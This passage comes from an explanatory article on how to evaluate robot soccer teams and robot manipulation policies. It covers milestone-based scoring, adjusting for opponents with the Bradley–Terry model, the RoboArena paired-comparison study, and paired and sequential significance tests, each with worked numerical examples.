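where b is the base score, q is the referees' rating of quality from 0 to 10, p is the penalty for errors such as collisions, and l is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when the robot relies on help such as remote control. With b = 100, q = 5, p = 10 and l = 0.5, the milestone is worth 50 points. This record shows where a robot succeeded and how much help it needed, which a soccer score does not.

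The organisers also tracked which modules came from other teams, and similar records would help identify inherited code in RoboCup. They multiplied a milestone's score by ten if the robot used another team's module, with up to a quarter of the points going to the module's developers. In the example, the borrowing team would receive 375 points instead of 50. The total score therefore rewarded sharing far more than performance, so only the individual milestone records are useful for judging reliability.

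Results should also be reported separately for each opponent. B-Human's 24 games in 2026 included six against HTWK Robots and four against whIRLwind Amsterdam. These two teams scored 9 of the 12 goals B-Human conceded. B-Human averaged about 9 goals a game against them and 14 against everyone else. Its overall average would therefore improve if it entered more events with weak opponents, even with the same software.

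A rating model can adjust for opponents. In the Bradley–Terry model, each team has a strength θ, and the probability that team A beats team B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

Fitting the model to many results gives estimates of team strength that account for the opponents each team faced. Wins alone cannot give a finite estimate for B-Human, because it is unbeaten and a higher strength always fits an unbeaten team's results better. Rating such a team would require goal differences or an assumption about which strengths are plausible.

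### Paired and sequential tests

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of model to robot policies. It compared seven policies for robot arms at seven universities. Each evaluator set up a scene and task of their choice, then ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator scored each attempt and chose a winner. Both policies faced the same scene, so a hard task or poor lighting affected both.

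The researchers collected 612 such comparisons. To produce a reference ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 attempts in total. After about 100 comparisons, the ranking from pairs agreed well with the reference, and better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. Part of this advantage may come from the reference using the same scenes as the pairs, while the conventional test used others. Atreya and colleagues also warn that free choice of scenes makes it hard to test the effect of a single change, such as a different camera angle.

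A soccer team that wants to isolate the effect of a learned component needs more control than *RoboArena* provides. The team could keep the robot and all other software fixed, place the ball and opponents in the same positions for both versions, and choose at random which version goes first. A referee who does not know which version is playing could judge the attempts.

Pairing can also make better use of a small number of attempts. Suppose an old policy and a new one are each tried once from the same 20 starting positions. Both succeed from 6 positions, both fail from 5, only the new policy succeeds from 8, and only the old one succeeds from 1. The new policy therefore succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts and the old one in 7 of 20, and Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.056. A paired test uses only the nine positions where the results differed. Nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly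 as 8–1 with probability p ≈ 0.039. The gain from pairing is larger when some positions are much harder than others.

Robots break and competitions have deadlines, so a team may want to stop testing as soon as it is clear whether a new policy beats the old one. Repeating an ordinary test after every attempt and stopping at the first p below 0.05 produces too many false positives. A sequential test avoids this. For example, the team could test the policies in pairs of attempts, one with each policy, and keep a score that starts at 1. It would multiply the score by 1.6 each time only the new policy succeeds and by 0.4 each time only the old one does. If the policies are equally good, these two factors are equally likely and average 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check the score after every pair and stop once it reaches 20.

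Seven successes in a row for the new policy would be enough to stop the test, since 1.6⁷ ≈ 27. A split of 8–1 gives a score of only 17, so the team would normally have to continue, even though the difference was significant in the fixed test of 20 pairs. Sequential testing needs somewhat stronger evidence at any given point, but it can end a clear comparison after a handful of pairs.
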